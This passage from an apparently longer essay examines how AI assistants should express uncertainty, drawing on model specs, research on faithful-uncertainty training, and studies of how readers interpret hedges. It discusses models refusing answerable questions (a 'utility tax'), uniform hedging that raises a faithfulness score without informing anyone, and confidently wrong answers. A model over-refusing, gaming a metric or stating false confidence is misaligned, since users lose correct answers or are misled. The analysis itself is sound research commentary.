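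Adding caveats can be just as paternalistic. Someone who has had insomnia for years and has read the trials might ask only what dose the trials used. An assistant that responds with warnings and advice to see a professional is also deciding what is good for them to read. It may do so because the company wants to protect itself, which is worse than paternalism because it isn't meant to benefit the user.

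Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes the underlying dilemma. People who face modern life without help risk being too overwhelmed by its complexity to act effectively. If they let AI systems frame their choices, they may act effectively, but towards goals that are less and less their own. An assistant's answer risks the first problem when it includes many caveats and the second when it offers a simple takeaway.

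The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defends nudging, replies that every choice comes in some frame, so objecting to framing in general is pointless. An assistant likewise has to put something first and leave something out. Koralus accepts that some framing is unavoidable, partly because nobody has the attention to reconsider every default, but doubts that it is as pervasive as Sunstein thinks. Many equivalent ways of presenting a choice lead to much the same results, and reliable framing effects are hard to find.

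Much of an answer's wording won't matter, but whether it sounds certain does, as the experiments on readers' confidence showed. Leaving out a caveat is also more than framing, because it changes what the reader knows, as when an assistant doesn't mention kidney disease. By contrast, an employer who enrols staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out changes only the default.

A user who asks for a short answer has consented to its length, so the length doesn't wrong them. It is less clear that they have consented to false confidence, because "probably a little" is as short as "yes, it really works". People who waive the caveats also don't know what they are waiving. Patients are in the same position when they ask a doctor to spare them the details, and we generally think the doctor may agree. But we also expect the doctor to mention any detail that would have made the patient want to hear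 more.

### One level of confidence, two readers

That expectation suggests a rule, that an assistant owes the reader a caveat when it could change what the reader decides. A worked case helps to test it. Suppose that the evidence justifies a confidence of 0.6 that a month of magnesium will noticeably improve a certain reader's sleep, and that a clean "yes" leaves the reader at 0.95. (Both numbers are invented.)

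How confident people need to be before they act depends on what they could gain or lose. If p is the chance that magnesium works, G is the gain if it does and C is the cost if it doesn't, then trying it is worthwhile on average when

> p × G > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (G + C)

One reader would have to put off a sleep clinic appointment to try magnesium first. For this reader, a success gains 3 points and a failure loses 7 points, so the threshold for trying it is 7/10, or 0.7. At the honest confidence of 0.6, trying magnesium is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 7 = −1 point on average, and the reader should keep the appointment. At 0.95, it seems to be worth 2.5 points, so the reader puts the appointment off. This is a mistake by the reader's own standard, however much anyone else thinks sleep or clinics are worth.

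Another reader has an unopened bottle in the cupboard and nothing to postpone. A success gains 7 points and a failure loses 3, so this reader should try magnesium if the probability that it works is above 0.3. The justified estimate of 0.6 and the reader's estimate of 0.95 are both above that threshold. The clean takeaway has made the reader too hopeful, but it hasn't changed what they do. The same is true of someone who would act only on near certainty, with a threshold above 0.95, because they wouldn't try magnesium at either estimate.

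| Acts when confidence is above | At an honest 0.6 | After a clean "yes" (0.95) | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Tries it | Tries it | None |
| 0.7 | Doesn't try it | Tries it | Wrong by the reader's own standard |
| 0.97 | Doesn't try it | Doesn't try it | None |

The clean takeaway changes the decisions only of readers whose thresholds lie between 0.6 and 0.95. If thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, that would be 35% of readers.

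The average loss can be worked out too. If we scale each reader's points so that G and C add up to 1, a reader with threshold t who wrongly acts loses t − 0.6 on average. For the reader with the clinic appointment, that is 0.1. Averaged over all readers, including the ones who lose nothing, the loss is half the square of the exaggeration:

> (0.95 − 0.6)² / 2 ≈ 0.061

Because the loss grows with the square of the error, small exaggerations do very little damage. An answer that left readers at 0.7 would cause an average loss of 0.005, about a twelfth as much. This makes the idea that a simplification can be true enough somewhat more precise. Excessive caution also harms readers. An evasive reply that left them at 0.4 would cause an average loss of 0.02, because those with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 would give up something worth trying, and they would be unlikely to find out.

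Under the rule, the assistant owes the caveat to the reader with the appointment but not to the one with the bottle, which is sensible. The rule also saves readers' limited attention, since most true caveats would change hardly anyone's decision.

This rule is hard to apply because the assistant seldom knows the reader's threshold. If "could change the decision" means that some conceivable person would decide differently, the assistant owes everybody every caveat. A workable version has to weigh how many readers a caveat would affect against how much they stand to lose. Under that version, the assistant would clearly include the warning about kidney disease, which concerns few people but could save them from serious harm, and would leave out a correction that moved confidence from 0.62 to 0.6.

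### What the decision rule leaves out

Even the improved rule covers only the decision the reader faces now. Grice compared information to money because people often give both without knowing how the recipient will use them. He thought speakers should therefore include a detail if it would help the listener answer a good range of later questions that the speaker can't foresee.

The reader with the bottle shows why. Suppose that a month later a large new trial gives a result that is four times as likely if magnesium doesn't work for people like this reader as if it does. The odds that it works should then fall to a quarter of what they were. If the reader started with a confidence of 0.6, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.375, which is a confidence of about 0.27. That is below the reader's threshold of 0.3, so the reader should stop taking it. If the reader started with the exaggerated confidence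 of 0.95, the odds fall from 19 to 4.75, which is still a confidence of about 0.83. The reader then reasons correctly about the trial but keeps buying magnesium because of the exaggeration, even though it made no difference to the first decision.

Readers also pass answers on, and a simple answer is easy to repeat. The reader with the bottle may repeat it to a sister whose threshold is 0.7, or whose kidneys are failing. A rule about the user's decision doesn't protect her, because she isn't the user. If she had heard "it might help a little, but check if you have kidney trouble", she would have had the warning that her brother didn't need. Many people will probably drop the caveat when they repeat the claim, but they can't pass it on at all if the assistant leaves it out.

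Finally, some people ask questions with no decision to make. DeVilling imagines a student who asks what caused the collapse of Bronze Age civilisations around 1200 BCE. A model might give 40% to invasions by the "Sea Peoples", 30% to climate change, 20% to a breakdown of interlocking systems and the rest to other theories, but answer only that the Sea Peoples caused it. None of the student's choices depend on the answer, so the decision rule doesn't require a caveat. But the student wanted to understand the collapse, and understanding, as Nguyen describes it, means seeing how the facts connect. A student who doesn't know about the rival explanations can't ask how they fit together, or whether drought might have driven the invaders to sea.

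## Instructing and training models to state their uncertainty

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to be honest about uncertainty. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and Anthropic does so in the constitution for its assistant, Claude. Writing the rule down isn't enough to make a model follow it, so researchers have also tried prompts and training.

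### The written rules

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent (which OpenAI calls the foundation), harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

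These values conflict when someone asks about magnesium and adds "yes or no, please". The user wants a short answer, but to be honest the model should indicate that the trials are weak, and to respect the user's agency it should give them enough information to decide. A new subsection of the Model Spec covers how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to work out what a person wants, so a history of asking for short answers would presumably favour another one. But OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance. It wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't address the situation, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Models therefore seem to be left to judge how much doubt to express in a yes-or-no answer.

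In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" as only a guideline in the February 2025 version of the spec. Guidelines were the weakest kind of instruction in that version, so a request for brevity could justify omitting a caveat more easily than stating a falsehood.

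Anthropic is more specific about omissions in the constitution it published in January 2026. It asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence, and to share relevant information unless something outweighs this, such as the information not being useful enough. It counts a false impression as deception if Claude intentionally creates it through technically true statements or selective framing, and it discourages deliberate vagueness. Anthropic also wants Claude to support people's own reasoning and to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, which presumably covers requests for a short answer. Claude still has to judge which caveats are useful enough to include. The rule against misleading framing covers only intentional cases, so it doesn't cover caveats that Claude unintentionally leaves out because of preference training.

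OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it is exploring training methods to help them do so, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relaying a Reuters report.

### The cost of refusing

A model could avoid most confident errors by declining every question it was unsure about, but it would lose many correct answers. Yona and colleagues call this loss a "utility tax". They simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 and adjusted its confidence scores until calibration was nearly perfect, so the whole loss came from the overlap between the scores of right and wrong answers.

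If this model answers all of 1,000 questions, it gets 750 right and 250 wrong. To cut its wrong answers to 50, or 5% of all questions, it has to withhold about 390 of its right answers, or 52%. It then gives 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so about 12% of the answers it gives are still wrong. It also declines 590 questions, about two thirds of which it would have answered correctly.

The loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher, and Yona and colleagues know of no method that comes close to that level on questions that depend on knowledge. A model can use an open rubric, which states the penalty for errors, to set its threshold, but not to separate right answers from wrong ones.

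Real models show the same tradeoff. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, most leading models answered nearly every question and made many errors, while those with fewer errors declined far more often. Yona and colleagues also warn that training a model to refuse obscure questions can make it evasive about familiar ones.

### Answering with the doubt attached

Yona and colleagues instead propose faithful uncertainty, in which the model still answers but words the answer as firmly as its confidence warrants. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it declines to give any of them, it avoids 40 errors but withholds 60 right answers. If it gives each answer and adds "I think so, but I'm not sure", the user gets all 60 right answers and has a reason to check.

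This proposal redefines a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge no longer counts as one. This is partly relabeling, because the 40 answers are still wrong, and a user who acts on them without checking is no better off than before.

A model with web search still needs this kind of self-knowledge to judge whether it knows enough to answer without searching, and how far to trust a page that contradicts what it learned in training. Yona and colleagues point out that a low error rate on a test with search may be due to good search results rather than the model's judgment.

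Product teams might object that users prefer decisive answers and may take constant hedging for incompetence. Yona and colleagues respond that their proposal is for factual questions, not creative work, and that a long reply can express doubt in just one place, such as a single date or line of code. This addresses the complaint about constant hedging, but it doesn't show that people will accept doubt about the very thing they asked. The experiments with chatbot users are stronger evidence against the objection, since marking an answer as low-confidence barely lowered its ratings.

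### Scoring the match

Researchers who want to train or test for faithful uncertainty need to measure it. The usual method is to split an answer into separate claims and find two numbers for each. *Decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only by how the answer words it. In practice an AI judge estimates it. *Confidence* is the share of the model's repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. Then

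> faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model states three claims without hedging, so each has a decisiveness of 1, but its confidence in them is 0.95, 0.6 and 0.4. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.05, 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.35, so the answer scores 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. If the model worded the claims so that readers rated their decisiveness at 0.95, 0.65 and 0.45, the gaps would shrink to 0, 0.05 and 0.05, and the score would rise to about 0.97.

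A model can also raise its score without distinguishing between the claims. If it put "maybe" in front of all three, with a decisiveness of 0.5 each time, the gaps would be 0.45, 0.1 and 0.1, for a score of 0.78. That is well above the flat version's score, even though Yona and colleagues reject uniform hedging because readers learn nothing from it about any particular claim.

The plain score also depends on the questions, because a model that is 95% confident about nearly everything can score 0.95 by never hedging. Researchers therefore sort answers into ten bands by confidence, average the scores within each band, and then average the ten results. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5 on this score. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically get 0.5 to 0.7.

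They describe 0.5 as the score of any model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. That is correct for a model that always sounds certain, but not for one that always hedges. If confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the bands are meant to ensure, a model with a fixed decisiveness of d scores

> 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

The score is 0.5 when d is 1, but 0.75 when d is 0.5. A model that said "maybe" before every claim could reach 0.75 without helping anyone decide which claims to doubt. An improvement from 0.5 to 0.7 could mean that a model has learned to report its confidence, or only that it has started to hedge.

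### Prompting: MetaFaith

The easiest way to change a model's wording is to instruct it. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measured how 16 models worded their answers to 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, which ranged from trivia to mathematics. Without special instructions, the models scored close to 0.5 or lower on average. They often sounded completely certain even when their answers changed each time they were asked the same question. Telling them to express uncertainty raised their scores by up to 0.2, and the exact wording of the request made little difference.

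Some methods that developers use to align a model's confidence with its accuracy made its words a poorer guide to that confidence. One has the model list relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence. On the trivia set PopQA, this method lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.21. A method can evidently have this effect even when it improves how well confidence predicts accuracy.

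In MetaFaith, the researchers give a capable model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a master prompt on how to write instructions for another model. They then place the resulting text in the standing instructions of the model they want to improve. The most successful version describes that model as having high "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning a good sense of its own uncertainty, and adds examples of hedging language. The method requires no retraining, so it also works on models whose internals are private.

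Averaged over the datasets, MetaFaith raised scores by up to 0.24 compared with simply asking models to express uncertainty. To see which part of the prompt was responsible, Liu and colleagues removed the references to metacognition and kept the hedging examples. The table shows the PopQA scores, given as a range where prompts written by the two models produced different results.

| Model | Simple request | Hedging examples only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
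|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The metacognitive framing, which Liu and colleagues conclude is crucial, does help, but in these four models the examples alone produced between half and four fifths of the gain. None of the scores is above 0.75, so a model could have matched them all by expressing the same well-chosen level of uncertainty in every answer. The AI judge's decisiveness ratings were also imprecise, correlating at about 0.67 with human ratings.

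People preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time. Both sets of answers came from models instructed to express uncertainty, so this is evidence that people prefer better hedging to worse. The study didn't test whether people prefer better hedging to no hedging.

### Fine-tuning on a model's own disagreements

Most training examples are fixed, but the right hedge depends on how reliably the particular model can answer the question. Training a model to respond "I'm not sure" about a fact it reliably gets right teaches it to fake doubt. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by making the examples from the model's own answers, a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning.

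The researchers took 5,654 questions from PopQA and had the model answer each one ten times. For each answer, they counted how many of the other nine contradicted it and turned the result into a phrase. An answer that 55% to 70% of the others supported became "likely", one above 90% became "certain", and one at 10% or below became "impossible". A second model then worked the phrase into the answer. In a simpler variant, the researchers added a sentence such as "It is likely" at the end instead. They then trained the original model on the rewritten answers. They didn't need to know which answers were right, because they aimed to change only how the model worded its beliefs.

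With hedges inside the sentence, the banded score rose from 0.53 to 0.79 for one small model, from 0.52 to 0.78 for a second and from 0.52 to 0.71 for a third. Asking the same models to express uncertainty raised none of their scores above 0.59. The second model did almost as well on two other trivia sets it hadn't trained on. The scores of 0.79 and 0.78 exceed the 0.75 that a uniform hedge can reach, which is fairly good evidence that the hedges carried information about individual answers.

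The training reduced that second model's accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points compared with its ordinary answers. The drop was up to 7 points compared with the same model under a prompt that asked for uncertainty, because that prompt had happened to improve its accuracy.

A high score doesn't guarantee a sensible reply, though. When a question asked who had directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." Elsley was its best guess, but because its guesses were so scattered, the method worded that guess almost as a denial. The same model used "impossible" for its own answer on 34% of the test questions and "almost impossible" on another 20%. A person would say "I don't know, but my best guess is Bryan Elsley", which makes clear that the name is a guess. Eikema and colleagues checked their AI judge against their own labels,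 but didn't ask readers what they made of such sentences.

They tried a different set of phrases and got a slightly better score of 0.80, but its lowest phrase, "highly improbable", has the same problem. Most of their answers also contained only one claim, while a reply about magnesium might contain ten. The team expects longer answers to need more careful ways of splitting claims and placing hedges.

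### Rewarding a model for judging itself

Reinforcement learning can reward faithful wording directly, without a fixed set of examples. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to put a confidence score after every sentence. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and the researchers estimated its actual confidence from how much those answers agreed. An answer earned reward for scores that matched this estimate, for scores that predicted correctness, for being correct, and for following the format. As in other training of this type, the model learned from how far each answer's reward was above or below its group's average.

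The new element is that the model also had to predict how well its scores would match. The researchers compared the prediction with the actual result:

> Z = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)²

If an answer was more faithful than the group's average, they multiplied that advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose two answers each have an advantage of 0.2, and 80% of the scores in each are close to the model's measured confidence. The model predicted 80% for the first answer, so Z is 1 and the advantage grows to 0.4. It predicted 30% for the second, so Z is 0.75 and the advantage grows to only 0.35. Training therefore favours the answer whose quality the model judged correctly. Answers below the average get no such adjustment, so the model can't make up for a poor answer by correctly predicting its quality.

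Each model trained on 2,000 PopQA questions. By the model's own estimate, its wording matched its confidence best on half of them and worst on the other half. In a separate stage, another model replaced the numbers with hedges suited to the reader and the occasion. A developer can change this second stage without repeating the expensive training.

The table gives average scores over ten datasets. They use a revised version of the banded score, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier results.

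| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With metacognitive feedback, hedges in words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The paper's main claim is that metacognitive feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63%. That figure comes from Qwen3, which ordinary training had left slightly worse than it started. For Llama the gain was 9%, and most of the improvement over the original model came from ordinary training with the right reward. I find it more impressive that the benefits of training on trivia carried over to mathematics and other subjects, where Faithful Uncertainty Tuning did less well. Accuracy also rose, from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen3, whereas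 Faithful Uncertainty Tuning cut Qwen3's accuracy to 38% in this team's experiments.

These small models also scored higher than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), even though the larger models had a MetaFaith prompt. But the small models were trained for the task, while the larger ones only received instructions, so the comparison provides little evidence of what the larger ones could learn. The larger models also answered far more questions correctly.

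Human judges preferred the final wording to that of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context. This isn't surprising, given sentences like the one about Bryan Elsley. As with MetaFaith, the judges chose between two kinds of hedged answer.

### What models mean by "probably"

A model could use hedges in its own way and still be informative. If it said "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident and "probably" whenever it was 50% confident, a reader could learn what each word meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this kind of consistency on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it. If a model used "I think" in three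 sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the value for "I think" was 0.8. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

Within one dataset, each phrase corresponded to a fairly stable level of confidence. A phrase's average confidence on the training questions differed from the model's confidence on new questions by 0.08 to 0.16. On a different dataset the difference rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, so a reader who had learned what the phrases meant on trivia couldn't rely on those meanings for science.

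The bigger problem was that the phrases meant nearly the same thing, even though the models' actual confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each dataset. Liu and Cohan took the average confidence behind each phrase, then measured the spread as the standard deviation of these averages divided by their mean. It was 0.16 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the mean for Gemini was 0.8, a typical phrase stood for a confidence only about 0.06 away from that.

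Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences with no hedge, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, though one small model was unaffected. For many models, then, readers can learn something from whether a sentence is hedged but little from which hedge it uses.

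Liu and Cohan also tried a metacognitive prompt like MetaFaith's on four models. The spread between phrases shrank in all of them, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. One would expect this if the prompt makes models hedge more often but not choose hedges more carefully, so it supports the suspicion that part of MetaFaith's improvement comes from general hedging. Both researchers had worked on MetaFaith, so they had no obvious motive to find this.

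The researchers instructed the models to use at most one hedge per sentence and kept the answers short. A longer reply can express doubt in other ways, such as setting out two possibilities, which the study wouldn't have detected. The study also didn't include the models trained with metacognitive feedback.

### Learning the style of doubt

A model can hedge in the right places without using its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare. Its hedges would often be appropriate, because models are less accurate about rare things, and it would score well on a test full of questions about obscure directors. But it would also hedge about an obscure director it could reliably answer questions about, and sound certain about a common topic on which its answers kept changing.

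The transfer from trivia to mathematics makes it less likely that the models with metacognitive feedback follow such a crude rule, though a subtler rule based on how difficult a question looks might also transfer. More direct tests change the model's internal state while keeping the question the same. Researchers have begun to run such tests by planting a concept in a model's internal activity and checking whether the model reports it. To test hedging, they could teach a model a single obscure fact and check whether it stops expressing doubt about that fact while still doubting related facts it wasn't taught.

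### Faithful and wrong

None of these methods corrects a false belief. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with their method can still be confidently wrong, because it reports whatever certainty it already had.

The alternative is to fit the wording to how often the model is right. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do this after the model has answered. They first use AI models in place of readers to estimate how confident the answer would sound. The estimate is a range of values, because people understand words like "probably" differently. They then correct the average of that range with a formula fitted to questions with known answers, look up phrases that convey the corrected confidence, and have another model rewrite the answer using those phrases. This improved calibration by up to 58% on questions like those used for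 the fitting.

The correction needs an answer key, which rarely exists for questions that people disagree about. It also can't separate answers that the model originally stated with equal confidence. If a model states everything flatly and is right 60% of the time, the formula will turn every answer into "probably". The answers are then well calibrated, but this is the uniform hedge again, and readers can't tell which answers are more likely to be right. Yeh and colleagues can avoid this by starting from another signal, such as how often the model's repeated answers agree, but the result then depends on how well that signal predicts accuracy.

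### Caveats that the score doesn't count

Even a perfectly faithful answer about magnesium can leave out the dispute among specialists. If a model's output includes the claim that specialists disagree in 20 attempts out of 20, its confidence in that claim is 1, and it should state the disagreement without hedging.

But the faithfulness score doesn't reward the model for mentioning it, because the score covers only the claims that an answer contains. Suppose the model replies "Magnesium helps you fall asleep" without hedging, and its confidence is 0.95. The reply scores 0.95. Now suppose it adds, also without hedging, that most of the evidence comes from older people, and its confidence in this is 0.6. The average gap grows from 0.05 to 0.225, and the score falls to about 0.78, although the reply has become more honest about the evidence. The model could regain the points by hedging the caveat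 properly, but also by deleting it.

Developers who train on this score would therefore need a second reward for including the conditions and disputes that matter to the reader. To assign it, someone has to compare the answer with the trials, because consistency among the model's answers can't show what an answer left out.

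## Layered answers and other ways to keep caveats visible

Training can change which claims a model makes and how firmly it words them, but designers still have to decide where on the screen each caveat goes. A *layered answer* opens with a short conclusion, followed by levels of further evidence and caveats that readers can scroll to or open. This seems to suit both a tired person who wants one line about magnesium and someone who wants to know who took part in the trials.

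Many readers will stop at the first layer. If it reads "Yes, magnesium helps you fall asleep" and the warning about kidney disease is behind a link marked "More", most people will see the claim without the warning, even though the company can truthfully say it provided the caveat. Designers therefore have to choose which caveats go in the first layer, and the choice depends on how many people read further.

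### How many people open the next layer

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested how people interpret a hedge when they have to hover or click to see its definition. In the study, 924 people read sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep deteriorating, and said what range they thought each term was meant to convey. US intelligence agencies have an official range for each of these terms. "Very unlikely", for example, means 5 to 20%. One group saw the official range in brackets after the term, a second could see it by hovering over the term with the mouse, a third could click a link to a table, and a fourth had only the words.

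The researchers scored each reply by how much it overlapped with the official range. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% and the official range was 5 to 20%, the two ranges would share 10 points (5 to 15) of the 19 they cover together (1 to 20), an overlap of 53%.

| Where the numbers were | Average overlap (%) | Looked at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32 | – |
| In a table behind a link | 39 | 47 |
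| In a pop-up over the term | 40 | 46 |
| In brackets in the sentence | 66 | – |

Those who clicked on the link did so for an average of two sentences out of eight. Counting those who never clicked, the group opened the table for only about one sentence in eight, the same rate an earlier study of climate reports found. People given the pop-up reported using it for about one sentence in four, but the researchers had told them about it because only 4 of 12 people in a pilot had noticed it.

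Every question in this experiment was about the meaning of a term, so participants had more reason to look it up than most readers have. But they had nothing at stake, and a person worried about their own health might open more. Even so, closing the gap between 39% and 66% would take a lot of extra motivation.

Chatbot users seem to behave similarly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the design of notices that warn people when a chatbot is manipulating them. In early trials, participants engaged most with tags directly beneath the message, and less when they had to do something to see the notice. The designers chose one compulsory notice, shown after people had had time to read the reply, and made further explanations optional.

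### Ratings that stay beside the result

Medical reviewers have used a kind of layering for years. GRADE, which Mah and Pitre used to grade the magnesium trials, has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomized trials start at high and lose levels for faults such as poor methods, conflicting results, too few participants, or participants who differ from the people the question is about. A GRADE summary-of-findings table has a row for each outcome that matters to patients, with the size of the effect, the number of trials and participants, and the certainty rating. Footnotes explain any lost levels.

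In such a table, the 17 minutes would appear next to a rating of low or very low. Even a reader who looks only at that row learns that the evidence is weak, and the footnotes explain why.

Cochrane, an international network that publishes reviews of medical evidence, adds a plain-language summary to each review for people without medical training. Writers of these summaries often match their wording to the GRADE rating. A treatment "probably" helps if the certainty is moderate and "may" help if it is low. Readers can therefore see the rating in the sentence itself, without opening anything. But this works only if they notice the "may" and understand it roughly as the writers intended, and research on climate reports gives reasons to doubt that they will.

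### How readers misread calibrated terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has tried harder than most organisations to define its hedges. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and Persson, 2022) describes how the IPCC's guidance uses confidence levels for the quality of the evidence and likelihood terms for how probable something is. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

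The public takes these terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarised a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages that found this in every sample. The average reading of "very unlikely", which is meant to indicate a chance of less than 10%, was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that some people even get the order of the terms wrong.

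The IPCC publishes the numerical range for each term, but at that time it put the ranges in a footnote to its summaries for policymakers, as Mother Jones reported. In the survey, half the participants saw the range beside each term instead. Their interpretations came closer to the official meanings in every sample, and also became more alike across languages. That matters for assistants because people treat a hedge in Japanese differently from one in English.

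Wintle and colleagues describe one climate study in which putting the numbers in the text raised the share of readings that matched the guidelines from 27% to only 40%. They suspect that the IPCC's overlapping ranges were partly to blame, since anything "very likely" is also "likely". Budescu recommends ranges that don't overlap and that fit the way people already use the words.

Climate scientists choose a term after assessing the evidence, but most models use "probably" and "perhaps" at nearly the same level of confidence. An assistant that wrote "probably (60–80%)" would therefore make its hedge clearer but not more informative.

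Wording can also slant an answer. The University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by UN risk language* (2025) describes eight experiments by the psychologist Marie Juanchich with more than 4,000 UK residents. People who read that an outcome was "unlikely" tended to think climate scientists disagreed about it, even when the scientists agreed. The phrase "there is a small chance" drew attention to why the outcome might happen and increased confidence in the prediction.

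Positive phrasing can also slant an answer. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment described as having "some possibility" of working as one whose effect was "quite uncertain", though other people had given the two phrases the same probability. More people would presumably buy magnesium after reading "there is a small chance that magnesium will help" than after reading "magnesium is unlikely to help". "It might help a little, but probably not much" includes both the positive and the negative, which may reduce the slant.

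### Numbers, words and trust

Companies may worry that a visible caveat will reduce users' trust. The main evidence on this comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK, 1,484,000. One group saw only the figure. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. Trust in the report's writers averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19.

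The range therefore reduced trust in the number almost not at all, while the sentence reduced it by a full point. But the sentence also made people think the number was more uncertain (5.82, compared with 4.78 for the range). This is reasonable, because the range shows that the figure is within about 5% of the truth, while "somewhat higher or lower" sets no limit. Part of the advantage of numbers may be that they made it clear the uncertainty was small.

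The second experiment complicates this explanation, because people's sense of how uncertain the figure was hardly changed when the researchers halved or doubled the range. Participants seem to have noticed the range without judging its width, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. Giving the numbers doesn't guarantee that readers will understand how much doubt there is.

A light hedge may not make a figure seem less certain to readers. In the third experiment, readers of "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure no more uncertain than readers of "116,000" did. In the fourth, on migration to the UK, adding "around" also didn't make the figure seem more uncertain. Such words are the easiest hedges for an assistant to add, and an automatic count of hedges would give it credit for them.

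On the BBC site, the team showed readers of a real article about unemployment one of three versions of the rate: 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or the estimate with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made readers see the figure as slightly more uncertain, but neither the range nor the word "estimated" significantly changed their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues later tested ranges around Covid-19 figures with 10,519 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). The ranges may have slightly reduced trust in the numbers, but they did not reduce trust in the source.

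Averages hide some differences in how people react to uncertainty. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In focus groups about breast-cancer screening, a graph with a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information.

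All of these ranges described the precision of a measurement. The main weakness of the magnesium trials is their quality, and readers react more strongly when told that evidence is poor. Van der Bles and colleagues left that kind of uncertainty to future research. An assistant that calls the trials weak will probably lower readers' trust in the claim about magnesium, as it should. A company has reason to avoid losing readers' trust in the assistant itself, but that loss was small or absent in these experiments.

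### Removing what might be wrong

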